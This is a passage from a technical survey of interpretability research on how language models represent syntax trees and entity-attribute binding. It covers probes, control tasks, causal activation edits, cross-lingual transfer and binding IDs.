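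The improvement is real, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The new distance always rises when the old one does, so a linear probe with the same matrix B would rank the pairs of words identically and produce the same minimum spanning tree as the curved probe. The curve changes which matrix training settles on. It flattens out at large distances, so training concentrates on close pairs, which determine the tree. White and colleagues mention this effect as a partial explanation for the improvement. In English, the overall ranking of distances became slightly less accurate. They also tried a polynomial curve, which can change the ranking for a given B, but it recovered more links in only two of the six languages.

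### From links to relations

The structural probe cannot distinguish a verb's subject from its object. In both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", each noun is one step from the verb and two steps from the other noun. Both nouns also have depth 1, so the depth probe doesn't help. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a suggestion from earlier work on BERT that the difference between two transformed vectors also encodes the relation between the words. The length of the difference would then show that a link exists, and its direction would show the kind of link.

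Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built a probe on this idea and called it the polar probe. It is again a single matrix B, and one part of its training objective is the same as before. The other part takes pairs of links and pushes their difference vectors to point the same way if the relation is the same (both link a verb to its subject, say) and to be perpendicular if it is not. Averaging the difference vectors for one relation gives a prototype v. To classify a new link, the researchers compute

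cos = B(hᵢ − hⱼ) · v / (‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ ‖v‖)

for every prototype and choose the relation whose cosine is furthest from zero. The sign shows which word hangs from which.

Unlike features such as Mary-patient, such a code would distinguish Fodor and Pylyshyn's "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Suppose every subject lies at offset s from its verb, every object at offset o from its verb, and the second verb at offset c from the first, where the three offsets are mutually perpendicular and have length one. If "loves" is at zero, "Mary" is at o, "hates" is at c and "Sally" is at c + o. The squared distance from "Mary" is 1 to "loves" and 2 to "hates", so Mary is the one John loves. The same three offsets are enough for both sentences, and for any other names and verbs. If models used this code, it would meet the third test of recovery, because its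 parts recombine.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the polar probe on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. It worked best at layer 16 in all three. They counted a link as correct only if its ends, direction and type were all correct. By that measure, the probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, 60.6% on Mistral and 62.9% on Llama. The Llama score was nearly double the structural probe's. When direction and type were ignored, the two probes recovered about the same number of links. On an untrained network, the polar probe could not distinguish between relations.

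BERT's higher score is understandable, because Mistral and Llama process text only from left to right. In "I know the girl", "know" and "girl" are one step apart in the tree, because "girl" is the object of "know". In "I know the girl left", they are two steps apart, with "left" between them. A left-to-right model computes the same vectors at "know" and "girl" in both sentences, so any probe of this type must predict the same distance for both, and at least one prediction will be wrong. The probe may still recover the right tree if it places "left" closer to both words than they are to each other, but BERT doesn't have this constraint.

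The polar probe's two training goals can also conflict. In "big red car", both adjectives modify "car". If the same relation always had the same offset, "big" and "red" would be at the same point, though they are two steps apart in the tree. The probe's directions and distances therefore can't both be exact.

Diego-Simón and colleagues compared 100 constructed sentences, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher", with shorter versions, down to "The book fascinates my teacher". The words of the main clause kept almost the same positions in the probe's space whatever came between them, which is evidence that models reuse offsets at different levels of nesting. The researchers judged this mainly from plots, and even the probe's most frequent trees for these sentences contained some errors.

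In a sequel, *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues studied meaning instead of grammar. The two can differ, since the subject of a passive sentence is not the one who acts. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of five kinds of structure, including who helps or follows whom, family trees and metro maps. Because related entities tend to appear close together in a description, they added a list of the entities in a fixed order at the end and read the vectors from that list.

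In the middle layers, the correlation between predicted and true distances reached about 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. The correlation for the type of relation was about 0.5 to 0.7. Both were close to 0 on an untrained copy of the network. The trained network's scores fell as the researchers added entities. In the helping-and-following texts, adding two entities cut the score for the type of relation by more than half. So the code extends beyond grammar, but so far only to small structures.

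### How the tree forms across layers

A sentence's tree could appear in a model's activations all at once or in stages. *Derivational Probing* (Someya et al., 2025) compared when two kinds of link become decodable. The first kind lies inside a phrase, such as the link between "positive" and "reviews" in "The film received positive reviews from critics". The second kind forms the frame of the clause by joining the main verb, here "received", to its direct dependents, such as "film" and "reviews".

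For each layer ℓ, Someya and colleagues trained a structural probe on a weighted mixture of the activations from all layers up to ℓ and measured the share of links recovered, S(ℓ). They then calculated the average layer at which the gains arrived:

E = Σ ℓ × (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))

If recovery of one kind of link rose from 40% at layer 0 to 60% at layer 1 and 70% at layer 2, with no gain after that, E would be (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30, or about 1.3.

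In both sizes of BERT, links within phrases had lower values of E than the frame of the clause, so the tree formed from the bottom up. In GPT-2, a left-to-right model, small and large structures emerged at about the same layers. The bottom-up order may therefore be particular to BERT. The experiment did not test when nested clauses form, because all the sentences had a single clause.

Someya and colleagues also asked whether choosing the right verb, as in "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid" rather than "avoids", depends on when the frame of the clause forms. The frame tended to have formed early when BERT-base made errors and late when BERT-large did, and they propose that the best time is in between. But BERT-base made only 16 errors in 1,000 sentences and BERT-large only 17, and the two models show opposite patterns.

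### Long and nested sentences

An average over ordinary text can hide failures on the sentences that need a tree most, because most grammatical links join words that are close together. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), by Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, tested for this. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using text from the web, and then applied them to about 80,000 constructed sentences. The sentences came in three patterns, each with one to three levels of nesting:

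- prepositional phrases: "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- centre embedding, with clauses in the middle: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- right branching, with clauses at the end: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

They checked whether the probe linked a verb to its subject in each sentence. To separate the effect of distance from that of extra nouns, they also used simple sentences with adverbs between the subject and verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves".

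Both probes became less accurate as the distance between words increased, but the polar probe declined more slowly than the structural probe. In the adverb sentences, which have no second noun to cause confusion, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. On ordinary text, both probes still did far better than a baseline that links neighbouring words.

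The probe's accuracy hardly depended on how predictable the words were. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured predictability by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave a word. In the constructed sentences, accuracy was slightly higher when the verb was surprising and slightly lower when the subject was. This counts against the idea that the probe works only on stock phrases, though sentences made of nonsense words are a harder test.

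In centre-embedded sentences, the probes were less accurate on the innermost subject and verb ("fox protects" in the example) when more clauses surrounded them, even though the two words are always close together. On such deeply nested pairs, the probes did no better than the untransformed activations, without the matrix B. The same happened in ordinary text with links ten levels deep. In right-branching sentences, the probes were less accurate on the middle clauses than on those at the beginning and end.

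Within a single centre-embedded sentence, however, the probe was most accurate on the most deeply embedded subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", which are adjacent. It was less accurate on "cat" and "chases", which are five words apart, and least accurate on the main subject and verb, "mouse" and "moves", which are nine words apart. Distance therefore reduced accuracy more than depth did.

The probe also failed on sentences much like the one about the keys. With a single prepositional phrase, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", it often attached both nouns to the verb, and wrong trees outnumbered right ones. A tree can't contain a loop, so attaching both nouns to the verb removes the link between "keys" and "cabinet" that shows which keys are meant. Errors were more common when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. They were somewhat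 less common with BERT-large. Hewitt had shown in his blog post that BERT-large kept subject and verb close together despite several nouns in between, but he used only four sentences and described the trees as otherwise incorrect.

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) measured the structural probe's accuracy for each type of grammatical relation in five models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. As linked words got farther apart, average accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. The probe did best on links in fixed expressions and on auxiliary verbs, and better on objects than on subjects. It did worst on relations that join clauses, such as the link between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Rarity doesn't explain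 the low scores, since some equally rare relations scored far higher.

Besides distance, the probe's accuracy depended mainly on how varied the words at the upper end of a relation were. More variety meant lower accuracy, even after allowing for distance. Vigneaux and colleagues measured variety with a form of entropy that counts words with similar vectors as nearly the same word. They conjecture that attention finds a word's partner less reliably when the possible partners lie in many different directions. If so, the code is less abstract than the ideal of one reusable offset per relation, which would work equally well for any pair of words. But the code isn't a by-product of which words tend to occur together, because none of these patterns appeared in the version of RoBERTa that Sinha and colleagues had trained on shuffled sentences.

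Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest three explanations for the failures. Most links in the probe's training text are short, so the probe may have learned to favour short links. The models may encode syntax in a way that no linear probe can read. Or the models themselves may get the structure wrong.

The last explanation probably doesn't account for everything, given the results on verb forms. BERT-large preferred the right verb in 98% of Someya and colleagues' test sentences. All of these sentences had a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, the pattern that most often misled the probes. But a model could score well on this test without a tree, because the subject was always the first noun. It could choose the right verb based only on whether that noun was singular or plural.

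## Does the model use the grammatical structure that probes find?

A probe can score highly even if the model doesn't use grammatical structure. The probe may have learned the grammar from its own training and be using the activations only to identify the words, or the activations may contain a syntax tree that the model doesn't use. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers argued mostly about what probes learn. More recent work often changes a model's activations and measures the effect on its output.

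### Could the probe have learned the grammar itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the model. Their simplest case is part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they drew a random category for every word in the vocabulary. If "cat" drew "past-tense verb", it kept that label in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is the gap between its two scores:

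selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo tagged 97.2% of words correctly but also got 71.2% of the random labels right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A probe that memorises this well could score highly on almost any task, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

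Hewitt and Liang also built a control for grammatical links, in which each word followed an arbitrary rule such as "always attach to the last word of the sentence". The small network recovered 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the arbitrary ones.

Selectivity depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes memorising easier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a control score reflects the probe alone. A method that looked highly selective in the paper's other tests still got 74% of random tags right.

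A more basic objection came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing an activation R reduces one's uncertainty about a tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once one knows the activation. Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty exactly, but it can't exceed a probe's average surprise at the correct tags, H_q(T | R). Therefore

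I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Suppose there are two equally common tags, so that H(T) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9 has an average surprise of −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about the tag. A better probe, which gives the correct tag a probability of 0.99, would raise this minimum to 0.99 bits. On this view, a more accurate probe always gives a better estimate, however complex it is. The choice between "the activations encode the structure" and "the probe learned the task" is then a "false dichotomy".

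Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, under the same theory, BERT's activations contain exactly as much grammatical information as the raw text, as long as different sentences get different activations. This is because the model computes its activations from the sentence, and computation can't add information about the sentence's grammar. A powerful enough probe could then find the tree in the text alone. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

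This agrees with Hewitt and Liang on most of what matters. The point of probing a model is to learn whether it represents the grammar in a form its later layers could use, and a simple probe is a crude but reasonable stand-in for those layers.

Pimentel and colleagues also found that some popular tests hardly needed context. They compared BERT with vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. For part-of-speech tags, BERT yielded a higher estimate in only five of eleven languages. For the type of grammatical relation between two words, its estimate was higher in every language, but by at most 12%.

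### Probing nonsense

Word meanings can reveal a sentence's syntax tree without any knowledge of grammar. For example, anyone who sees "chef", "cooked" and "meal" can guess which of them belong together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this kind of clue by replacing words in annotated English sentences with made-up ones that had suitable endings, much as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky". This produced sentences like "The plice smeffed the troaves". The tree stays the same, so a probe that had learned to read only grammar should do equally well on both versions.

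They trained two kinds of probe on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa's representations of ordinary text. One kind, trained directly to choose the right tree, recovered on average 15.4 percentage points fewer links in the nonsense sentences. The other, the structural probe, was scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances in the tree. On the nonsense sentences, BERT's lead over a baseline that always guesses the most common tree for a sentence of that length shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than a baseline that links each word to the next.

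Hall Maudslay and Cotterell declined to draw conclusions about the models from this, because the probes had never been trained on nonsense. The models had never seen the made-up words either, so they may have analysed those sentences less well. But when scored on the links, BERT still beat a baseline of word vectors and positions by 20.4 points on sentences that had lost most of their meaning. Clues from word meaning evidently inflated the earlier scores, but they can't account for everything the probe recovered.

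Those models are now old, but control tasks remain in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends selectivity as a check on probes. Researchers also adapt the controls to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would lead a model to the right answer if patched in. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could rely on position alone. One control therefore gave a random label to each position in the chain instead of to each word.

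### Do models with clearer trees have better grammar?

If models rely on the trees that probes find, models with more readable trees might make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, RoBERTa, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of English sentences. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, and the model passes if it gives that one a higher probability. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) explains that a model matching verbs to the nearest noun would prefer "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" and fail.

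The structural probe's score explained only 4.9% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models. Models that scored ten points higher on the probe were, on average, about 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP, and a relationship at least that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Two other syntax probes predicted BLiMP accuracy even less well. On subject-verb agreement, where a syntax tree should help most, models with higher probe scores did slightly worse, though the difference was well within the range expected by chance.

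Probe accuracy had a clear relationship with model performance on only one of BLiMP's thirteen grammatical phenomena, which is whether a word such as "himself" matches the noun it refers to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result. Their control probe, trained to recover how similar two words are in meaning, has nothing to do with syntax trees, yet it predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. With so many comparisons, an unrelated probe can predict performance on some test by chance.

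They also checked, in four difficult sets of sentences, whether the probe had found the one link that decides the answer, such as the link from subject to verb. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of the pairs for most models, about as often as two coin tosses would agree.

These results are good evidence against using a probe score to rank models by grammatical ability, but weaker evidence that models don't use their trees. The overall result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with only 32 models the true value could plausibly be between about −0.1 and 0.6. A model might also rely on a tree stored in a form that a linear probe reads poorly. Agarwal and colleagues didn't alter any activations, but they cite an earlier experiment that edited the information a probe had found. Those edits could change a model's behaviour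 in predictable ways, though not reliably across models and probes.

### Why attention patterns can mislead

Another way to look for grammatical structure, without training a probe, is to check which earlier words a model attends to. However, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can handle nested structure without its attention tracing that structure, even in one of the simplest nested languages.

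The language consists of strings of balanced brackets of several types. "({})" is valid and "({)}" is not, because each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A programmer would check this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket arrives. An interpretable transformer would do something similar, and attend mostly to the last unmatched bracket.

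Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on brackets of two types, nested up to four deep. All predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most did not show the stack-like pattern. The patterns varied even between copies that differed only in their random starting weights. On one test string, the patterns of two copies differed by 2.2 to 2.3 on average, compared with 2.85 for pairs of random patterns.

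They also proved that a model can solve the task perfectly while attending equally to everything. A simplified example gives the idea. Suppose the first layer has already worked out the type and depth of every bracket. Let each opening bracket add 1 to a coordinate reserved for its type and depth, and let its partner subtract 1 from the same coordinate. For "({()" the contributions are:

- "(" adds 1 to round-at-depth-1
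- "{" adds 1 to curly-at-depth-2
- "(" adds 1 to round-at-depth-3
- ")" subtracts 1 from round-at-depth-3

The innermost pair cancels, which leaves an unmatched round bracket at depth 1 and an unmatched curly bracket at depth 2. The curly bracket is deepest, so the next closing bracket must be "}". The second layer can average the tokens' contributions instead of summing them, so it can give every token the same weight. The contributions then encode the nesting, and a plot of the attention weights would be flat.

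More generally, a matched pair has to cancel whatever the current token is. Let u and v be the first layer's vectors for an opening bracket and its partner, q₁ and q₂ its vectors for any two closing brackets that might be the current token, and M the matrix that turns two vectors into an attention score. The requirement is

(u − v)ᵀ M (q₁ − q₂) = 0

When the current token changes from one closing bracket to another, the scores of the opening bracket and its partner must therefore rise or fall by the same amount. Wen and colleagues proved, under some technical assumptions, that a two-layer transformer of this type must meet this condition to predict strings of every length perfectly. A great many attention patterns meet it, and most of them look nothing like a stack.

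Inspecting a single weight matrix can be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues proved that one can approximate any transformer by taking a larger one with random weights and setting some of its weights to zero. This method can produce two transformers that compute different things but have the same numbers in any one chosen matrix, so someone who inspected only that matrix couldn't tell them apart.

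The proofs concern methods that look at one part of a network in isolation. They don't rule out analyses that follow a computation through the whole network, or experiments that change a part and measure the effect on the output. They also don't imply that readable patterns never arise. The condition on attention assumes a two-layer network whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket.

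The trained models in the experiments hadn't fully learned the rule, since they were much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, far longer than any in their training. Some of their odd attention patterns may therefore come from imperfect solutions, but this doesn't explain the flat pattern, because the proof covers strings of any length.

### Editing grammar from the inside

Researchers have often used filler-gap sentences when editing activations to test whether a model uses grammar. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes three words earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. A model should predict a full stop after this sentence, but an object such as "him" after "I know that the man liked".

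Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, compared seven constructions that contain gaps, among them:

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was … | The boy and the man liked him. |
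| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. |

They used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that changes an activation along one direction only. If b is the activation from the sentence without a gap, s is the activation at the same place in the sentence with one, and a is a direction of length one, the edited activation is

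b + (s·a − b·a) a

If b = (2, 1), s = (1, 4) and a = (0.6, 0.8), then b·a is 2.0 and s·a is 3.8, so the edit adds 1.8 times a to b and gives (3.08, 2.44). The part of b at right angles to a doesn't change. The researchers keep the language model fixed and train the vector a until the edit makes the model continue as it would after the other sentence.

They scored each edit by how far it shifted the odds. If "him" was nine times as likely as a full stop before the edit and a full stop was nine times as likely afterwards, the score is log(9 × 9), or about 4.4.

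Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on six constructions and applied them to the seventh, in three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. At every position in single-clause sentences, the edits affected the held-out constructions significantly more than they affected two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used verbs such as "ran", which take no object and so are likely to be followed by a full stop. The directions therefore do more than make full stops more likely.

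Grammatical theory would predict this kind of sharing, but not the ways in which the transfer was uneven. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were people ("who") or both were things ("what"), even within a single construction, although linguists don't think this difference affects the structure. Effects also tended to transfer from common constructions to rarer ones, so a direction learned from embedded questions could help to control a rarer construction such as "Who the man liked was …". Relative clauses were an exception, since they are very common but their effects transferred little to other constructions.

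The most relevant test for nesting applied a direction learned from one-clause sentences to two-clause sentences, where the filler and the gap are in different clauses. The direction worked on the first few words, as expected, because a left-to-right model has no information yet about whether a second clause is coming. Its effect then dropped sharply at the first verb and recovered only gradually on the way to the second verb. Boguraev and colleagues describe the transfer between clauses as weak, but it should have been strong if models reused the same parts at every level of nesting. Part of the drop may come from the choice of verbs, because verbs that introduce a clause, such as "say", differ from the ones in the training sentences.

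These experiments also change much less than a tree. The edit switches a single fact on or off, roughly "a filler has not yet been matched to its gap", and a list of active concepts could include that fact. The edit changes whether the model predicts an object after "liked", but it doesn't test whether the model represents who was liked. By the second test of recovery, the model does use grammatical information, but that information is simpler than binding.

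A much smaller model learned something similar. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment on a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by the age of twelve. They compared ordinary questions ("What did the student read?") with topicalisation, which is very rare in everyday English. The scores were:

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
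|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The effects transfer in both directions, but the score is logarithmic, so the losses are larger than they look. Desai and Nair expected questions to transfer better because they are much more common, but they transferred worse. With 10 million words of training text, the scores were only about 3. Children show some sensitivity to these sentences at 18 months, so the model seems to need far more text than a child does.

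### Which parts of the model do the work?

Distributed alignment search learns its direction from examples, so it can overfit to them. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) tested directions for filler-gap sentences on new vocabulary and new sentence templates, and found that the directions did not generalise. This weakens the evidence from the 2025 study, whose test sentences closely resembled its training sentences.

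Kumon and Yanaka therefore used ordinary activation patching, which needs no training. They replaced the output of one attention head or other component with its output on the paired sentence. In Pythia 1B, three heads carried most of the information to the final verb: two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, counting from zero. The same three heads had the largest role in all seven filler-gap constructions, and the results also held for new words and templates. The early layers process the filler, these heads carry the information to the verb, and later layers turn it into a prediction. Larger Pythia models and two versions of Gemma 3 also used a shared mechanism across the constructions.

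The studies support the same main conclusion, that different filler-gap constructions share mechanisms. Patching a head shows that the same component carries the information in every construction, but the information could take a different form in each. A transferable direction would show that the form is the same, but the failure to generalise puts that finding in doubt.

Not all grammar works this way. Kumon and Yanaka also studied "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context, such as a negation or a question. For example, a sentence can begin with "No student has liked any" but not with "The student has liked any". The important components varied across the eight such contexts they tested, and they found no common mechanism. They suggest this is because these words depend on meaning as well as syntax, in a way that differs between contexts.

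To check that the three heads mattered beyond their own test sentences, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' output by factors of up to 1.5 and ran the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences rose or stayed the same, including on types of gap they had not used to find the heads. The model also got better at subject-verb agreement when a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb, and improved noticeably on centre-embedded sentences. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may help the model capture hierarchical structure in general, not only gaps.

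Although this claim is about individual components, the objection from bracket languages doesn't apply to it. Kumon and Yanaka identified the attention heads by changing them and observing the effect on the output, so they didn't rely on the attention patterns having a particular form.

### From one language to another

If a direction represents grammar and not particular words, it might also work in another language. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this in four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They covered fifteen languages and three phenomena, though not every phenomenon exists in every language:

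- number agreement ("The man near the cabinet is", "The men near the cabinet are")
- the gender of a pronoun ("James lied because he", "Mary lied because she")
- filler-gap sentences

For each phenomenon, they learned a direction in one language and applied the same edit in another. For example, a direction learned from English singular and plural subjects could push an Italian sentence from "è" ("is") towards "sono" ("are"). The effect in other languages was significantly larger than in the controls for all three phenomena in all four models. One control paired the same sentences with ungrammatical continuations, such as "dog" and "run" after "The man beside the car".

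To check for overfitting, they also tested the directions for number agreement and filler-gap sentences on grammatical continuations that had not appeared in training. Most of the effects stayed significantly above the controls, so the directions probably don't just boost particular words or their translations.

The edits carried over better between languages with similar grammar. This held at every position tested, and grammatical similarity explained the pattern better than language family did. The cause is hard to isolate because languages with similar grammar also tend to share related words and break into similar tokens. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, since the edits also worked between languages with different scripts.

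Directions for one phenomenon had much less effect on the others. Within a language model, number agreement in Italian may therefore have more in common with number agreement in Bulgarian than with filler-gap dependencies in Italian. Kumon and Yanaka's three heads helped with both agreement and gaps, which is consistent with this result if the same heads can carry several separate pieces of grammatical information.

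## How does a model record which attribute belongs to which entity?

Suppose a text says "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". A language model asked for Bob's city should answer "Bangkok". It learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text connects Bob with Thailand, so the model's activations must contain that connection. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this example to work out what form the connection takes. Simple texts like this are useful because researchers can change a single pairing and know exactly how the answer should change.

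### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt propose that large models mark an entity and its attribute with the same abstract tag, called a binding ID. In a text that pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, "Alice" and "France" get ID 1, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get ID 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute whose ID matches Bob's. The IDs don't depend on the words, so a text about Carol and Peru would use the same ones. A model could also record a pairing without IDs, by copying "Alice" into the vector at "France".

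Formally, the hypothesis says that two binding functions determine everything about these activations that affects the answer. Γ_E(e, k) gives the activation for entity e with ID k, and Γ_A(a, k) gives the activation for attribute a with ID k. Feng and Steinhardt further propose that each function is a simple sum:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is the vector for the word and b is the vector for the ID. (Each "activation" is really a stack of vectors, one for every layer.) The four important tokens in the example would then hold:

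- Alice: f_E(Alice) + b_E(1)
- France: f_A(France) + b_A(1)
- Bob: f_E(Bob) + b_E(2)
- Thailand: f_A(Thailand) + b_A(2)

If Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, the same eight vectors would appear, but France would come with b_A(2) and Thailand with b_A(1). So the linear representation hypothesis still holds at each token. A list of concepts for the whole text would still not contain the pairing, but a list for each token would, provided that it included the IDs and its reader knew which ones match. The scheme also doesn't need a separate vector for every pairing, since it adds only a few ID vectors to those for the words.

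### Three predictions

If an activation contains only a word and an ID, it should be possible to replace the word without changing the pairing. Feng and Steinhardt call this factorizability. They ran LLaMA-30B on texts like the one about Alice and Bob, then replaced the activation at the first country with the activation from the same place in a text about other people. If the new activation came from "Italy", it would also carry ID 1, so the model should now put Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. The model's answers changed as predicted, and they also did so when the researchers replaced the name's activation instead. When they replaced both and asked about the old name, the model gave every city roughly equal probability.

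The model could also produce these results by matching the first name with the first country by their positions in the text, so Feng and Steinhardt tested position independence. LLaMA applies position information only when one token attends to another, which let them change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. When they gradually shifted the two names until the names had swapped positions, the answers hardly changed. Shifting the countries had a small effect, making a country that appeared later somewhat more likely as the answer to either question. This bias is the same for Alice and Bob, so it doesn't record which country belongs to whom, and the researchers corrected for it in their accuracy scores.

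The third prediction is the most specific, since it concerns changing the ID alone. Nobody can observe b_A(1) or b_A(2) directly, but their difference is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt took 500 samples and averaged the difference between the activations at the second country and the first. The countries varied from text to text, so the word vectors cancelled out and left

Δ_A = b_A(2) − b_A(1)

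Adding Δ_A to the activation at "France" turns f_A(France) + b_A(1) into f_A(France) + b_A(2), which matches Bob. Subtracting it from "Thailand" gives that country to Alice. The same method works for the names. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text:

| Edit | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
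| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the best evidence that the IDs work by matching. Either exchange alone reverses the answers, but making both restores the original answers, which would be unlikely if the edits were merely disrupting the model.

The model also used the new pairings in further reasoning. In a harder task, the question gave a favourite colour for the resident of each city and asked which colour one of the people liked. LLaMA-65B answered correctly 73% to 79% of the time. Swapping the IDs of either the names or the countries reduced accuracy, measured against the original text, to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both brought it back to 71% to 77%.

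### How general are the IDs?

The IDs that LLaMA-13B uses to link entities to attributes seem to form a continuous range rather than a fixed set of labels. Feng and Steinhardt gave both entity-attribute pairs in a text the same ID, which reduced the model's accuracy to chance. They then added new vectors made by mixing the differences between the IDs of a first, second and third pair. Most mixtures worked as IDs, even ones well outside the range of the originals, and the model confused the two pairs only when their new IDs were close together. Random vectors didn't work, so the IDs seem to occupy a subspace in which the distance between two IDs determines how well the model can distinguish them.

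IDs from one kind of text often work in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs from texts about three people and three countries, then put in IDs estimated from other tasks:

| Source of the IDs | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| The capitals task itself | 88% |
| The same facts, with all the names listed before the countries | 87% |
| Foods that people like | 80% |
| Colours of shapes | 71% |
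| Short biographies | 47% |
| No IDs | 30% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

Guessing would give 33%. In the second row, the names and countries share one sentence and are matched by "respectively", so the IDs do more than record which words share a sentence. The low score for biographies may be partly due to the method, because each attribute was a whole sentence and the researchers expected their edits to fail on attributes longer than one token.

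This result does better on the three tests of recovery than any result for syntax trees. The pairing can be decoded, it controls the answer, and its parts can be recombined because the same ID vector works with any name or country. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and their edits became more reliable as models grew.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in a multiple-choice task. A text labelled the options "Negative" and "Positive" with letters, and the model had to choose the letter that fitted a film review. Copying the activations at the end of the word "Negative" from a text that labelled it differently almost completely changed which letter the model chose. Under the ID scheme, this should have had no effect, because the word and its place in the list were the same in both texts. The model had apparently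 stored the letter itself in those activations, which they call direct binding.

### IDs as places in an order

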